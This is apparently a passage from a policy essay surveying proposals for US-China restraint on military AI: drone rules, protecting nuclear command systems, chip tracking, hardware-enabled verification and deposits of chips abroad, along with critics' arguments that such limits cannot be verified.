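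If both sides programmed their machines to fire only when fired upon, neither side's machines would start a fight. But rules that put a force at a disadvantage tend to collapse. Before the First World War, the law of the sea expected a warship to stop a merchant ship and ensure its crew's safety before sinking it. Submarines that surfaced to do this exposed themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Drones that must keep their distance have a similar weakness. A crowd of fishing boats could push them out of an area by advancing, whereas a human crew might hold its ground.

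The two countries already have agreements of this kind for crewed forces, from 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued, partly because the two navies disagree about where such rules should apply. China claims most of the South China Sea and rejects the description of the Taiwan Strait as international waters. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement, which applied to the high seas, had a similar problem. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

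Rules can reduce the harm from a clash even when they fail to prevent it. When Chinese and Indian troops fought on their Himalayan border in 2020, both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. CNAS thinks this probably kept the death toll down. It also notes some support in China for such rules, since Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, recommended in 2020 that China and the United States use the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example for measures on military AI.

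It is less promising to mark machines with lights, paint or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. A light that means "a human is in control" doesn't prove that one is, whereas a fighter pilot who tips a wing lets the other side see the missiles underneath. The light could also do harm if a rival trusted it but misunderstood it.

### Which uses to govern first

Even willing governments cannot write rules for every military use of AI at once. In a Brookings essay, Melanie Sisson divides the task into governance regimes, which make an AI-powered military crisis less likely, and preparedness regimes, which limit the harm if one happens. She then looks for a way to decide which causes of crises, and which responses to them, to govern first, but there is no accepted method for estimating how likely any such crisis is.

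Officials can sometimes rank risks without estimating the probability of each. Suppose a mistaken attack on a nuclear command system would do 10,000 times as much harm as a collision between two drones. Preventing the attack deserves attention first unless collisions are more than 10,000 times as likely, and officials might agree that the ratio is lower than that even if they disagree about both probabilities. Collisions should still be addressed early because rules for them are easier to write and check.

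Xiao, in reply, calls Sisson's ranking a constructive place to start because experts could discuss it in technical terms. But Xiao would begin by building trust. The two countries would first name the subjects closed to cooperation, then exchange ideas on less sensitive ones, such as safety principles, best practices and help for developing countries. This is probably more acceptable to both governments, but it would tell neither of them much about the other's targeting software. Xiao's strongest example of cooperation, the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, dealt with perhaps the most sensitive subject of all.

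### Keeping AI out of attacks on nuclear command

The September 2026 proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* go further because they would prohibit certain actions. They came from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University's security centre have run since 2019. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own or deciding to use nuclear weapons, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the term for different levels of autonomy.

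Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. Both versions would also allow any attack that a person had ordered. An officer could approve a plan on Monday, let an AI agent carry it out on Friday and claim to have obeyed the rule. The victim would find the same malicious code whether or not a person had ordered the attack. In 2015, both governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the promise was short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

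A simpler rule would be for both countries to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems altogether. Each could then look for violations in its own networks, without sending inspectors abroad, and any intrusion would break the rule, whatever its purpose. Such a promise would also reveal more about intentions, for the same reason that giving up submarine hunters would in Jervis's example.

Cheating would still be possible. If defenders had a 20 per cent chance of finding an intruder in any one year, the intruder would have about a one-in-three chance of going undetected for five years. Even after finding it, the victim would have to establish who had sent it. Intelligence agencies on both sides would probably object to giving up access to a rival's command system, since that access can give warning of an attack. Some networks may carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces,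 and a commander fighting over Taiwan would not want to leave those networks alone.

CNAS suggests another nuclear limit, a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed aircraft or submarines designed to return to base. It knew of no country that had fielded such a craft with nuclear weapons, so countries would give up little by agreeing. CNAS is more cautious about banning systems that retaliate automatically. A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want such a system, and without it might be more tempted to strike first or to launch on a false alarm.

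### Places and tests

Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. A rival can see a drone but not its level of autonomy, so a ban on all uncrewed craft would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones. A ban would help most in places that both countries claim or patrol, but either might see staying away as weakening its position. CNAS therefore expects the idea to work best where the parties already agree that a region is in dispute.

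A withdrawal may also fail to reassure the other side. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans meant this as restraint, but the Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit. Agreeing beforehand on what a withdrawal means might prevent such a misreading, although a carrier out of range of Chinese missiles really is safer to fight from.

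Published testing rules are the least controversial limit. The armed forces would explain how they test AI weapons without releasing the results, much as the American military promotes legal reviews of new weapons without publishing the individual reviews. A rival would learn that the other side takes care, though not that it intends to hold back. Good testing advice also helps a rival field weapons that work. This benefits both countries if it prevents weapons from misfiring in a crisis, but harms them if the rival later uses those weapons effectively.

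Civilian developers' safety disclosures are a modest start. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (Korea Times, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that five of China's ten leading model developers had published safety results alongside a release in the past year. The article recommends that the two countries aim for visibility into each other's fears and safety work rather than for trust, and that they keep their AI talks separate from economic competition. The two governments have instead run the talks through trade officials.

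### Tracking chips and checking what they do

Restraint would be more credible if each side could verify it. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are made in a few factories and housed in large data centres. An international register of factories, chips and data centres would make a big AI project harder to hide. It would do little to verify limits on a drone's vision software, which can run on one small chip.

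Monitoring could also be built into AI hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, attached to an AI chip, that could confirm what the chip had done and restrict what it could do next. A sealed enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it. Inspectors could then check that a data centre had followed agreed rules without seeing its secrets.

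Both countries would have to trust the design. Chinese engineers would look for American backdoors, with some reason, since experts have long suspected the National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the device together, with each side justifying every choice, or fitting it with two processors, one from each bloc, that must agree. Doubling the hardware might raise the device's cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

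Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. One proposed check is to test one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If those tests always expose tampering, the chance of catching a cheater depends on how many altered devices the cheater needs.

| Altered devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Aarne and Petrie have other layers of protection in mind, including cameras, foreign staff on site and random delivery of chips to customers. Still, the table shows that such a system would catch the secret training of a powerful model more easily than the theft or retraining of a finished one. Secret training would take many compromised chips, while theft might take only one, and a few would be enough to retrain the model for a forbidden purpose. The system would therefore suit a limit on superintelligence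 projects better than a limit on targeting software.

Kimmel doubts that China would agree even to declare its computing power, because it may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it. He thinks China's current nuclear build-up is a guide to how it would respond, because China appears to prefer catching up over negotiating from a weaker position.

### Model rules, deposits and locked weapons

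Patell and Guest propose putting restraint into the AI systems themselves. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their models to behave. The government could publish its procedure for changing the text and record any removal. Users might easily get around the rule, but a visible change to it would warn other countries. The Pentagon, which refused Anthropic's much narrower limits, would probably be the main opponent.

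A state could make its restraint more credible by depositing something valuable that it would lose if it attacked. The United States, for example, could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them over the internet. If it launched an AI-enabled first strike, the host could seize or destroy them. Leaving the chips there indefinitely would prevent the United States from waiting until it got its deposit back and then attacking. But Patell and Guest have no good way to set the size of a deposit, because one large enough to deter an aggressor with a decisive lead may be more than any Congress would risk. They speculate about depositing historical treasures, which advanced AI would not make more plentiful. An aggressor might also take the deposit back by force, unless the host destroyed it first.

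Two further ideas apply directly to weapons and other assets. Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets as soon as a monitoring system detected an American first strike. An enemy that fooled the system could disarm the United States without firing a shot, and that risk is reason enough for any president to refuse automatic degradation.

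| Mechanism | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Satellite images and trade records that reveal large data centres | An international body, and a way to find small or hidden stocks |
| Hardware guarantees | Security modules in commercial devices | A design that both countries trust, and probably several years of development |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Specifications that developers already publish | Models that obey reliably, and proof that military versions do too |
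| Chips held abroad | Remote use of foreign data centres | A neutral host willing to defy Washington, and a large enough deposit |
| Active shields | Locks that stop unauthorised officers from firing nuclear weapons | Software that can recognise aggression, and a lock that binds the whole government |
| Automatic degradation | Nothing comparable | A trigger that nobody could fake or switch off |

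Patell and Guest call the last three speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. They intend these ideas for a future in which the danger of preventive war looks much greater. Only holding chips abroad could start with existing technology, so the obstacle to it is mainly political.

### Would limits bind only the honest side?

Dodge and Hochberg reject this whole line of work. They think it is a category error to treat AI as a weapon that can be counted and capped, because countries compete over chips, factories, electricity and engineers. They expect a treaty to bind only the United States. The Soviet Union, they say, had an extremely poor record of keeping arms agreements, and its treaties with Washington made it harder for Americans to learn about the weapons involved. International cooperation could also spread the technology, just as some equipment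 and training from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme ended up in nuclear weapons projects.

They cite estimates that American and allied control over advanced chip-making has a half-life of five to ten years, and they would use that time to deny China chips rather than bargain the advantage away. They also disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the section arguing that inspectors could not verify compliance with limits on AI. The argument should be judged on its merits whoever drafted it, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has made the same case. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

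The verification objection is much stronger against limits on software than against rules of conduct. A state can see that a drone came too close to a ship, or that an intruder was inside a command network, without inspecting code. Some promises also need no checking. CNAS notes that if the United States wants human control over its nuclear weapons for its own safety, it can keep that rule whatever China does.

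Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on tracking chips. They describe servers with restricted chips that allegedly passed through Singapore under false papers, and Chinese buyers who sought access to the same chips through cloud services. If American officials cannot track the chips, some will get past export controls, and if they can track them, they can also count them. But export controls can keep China behind despite some smuggling, while a few hidden chips could defeat a ban on a particular military use.

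The Soviet record supports them only in part. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme whose scale the West learned from a defector in 1989. It also broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but American satellites could see the radar and found it in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar.

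CNAS accepts that democracies are more likely to keep their agreements, which gives them particular reason to worry about being cheated. The practical answer is to start with rules that would do little harm if the other side broke them. The United States would lose some staff time if China ignored an incident channel, but it could lose a war if China secretly broke a ban on AI-guided missiles. On present evidence, this approach rules out a US-China ban on autonomous weapons, but not notices, rules for drones or a promise to stay out of nuclear command systems.

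Whether limits would give up an American lead, as critics charge, also depends on the measure. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel would neither slow innovation nor change the balance of power in AI. A cap on computing power would do both. It would favour China if it slowed the United States while China caught up, and the United States if it froze computing power at present levels. Global Times warns of the second outcome when it says that the language of arms control could entrench existing gaps in technology.
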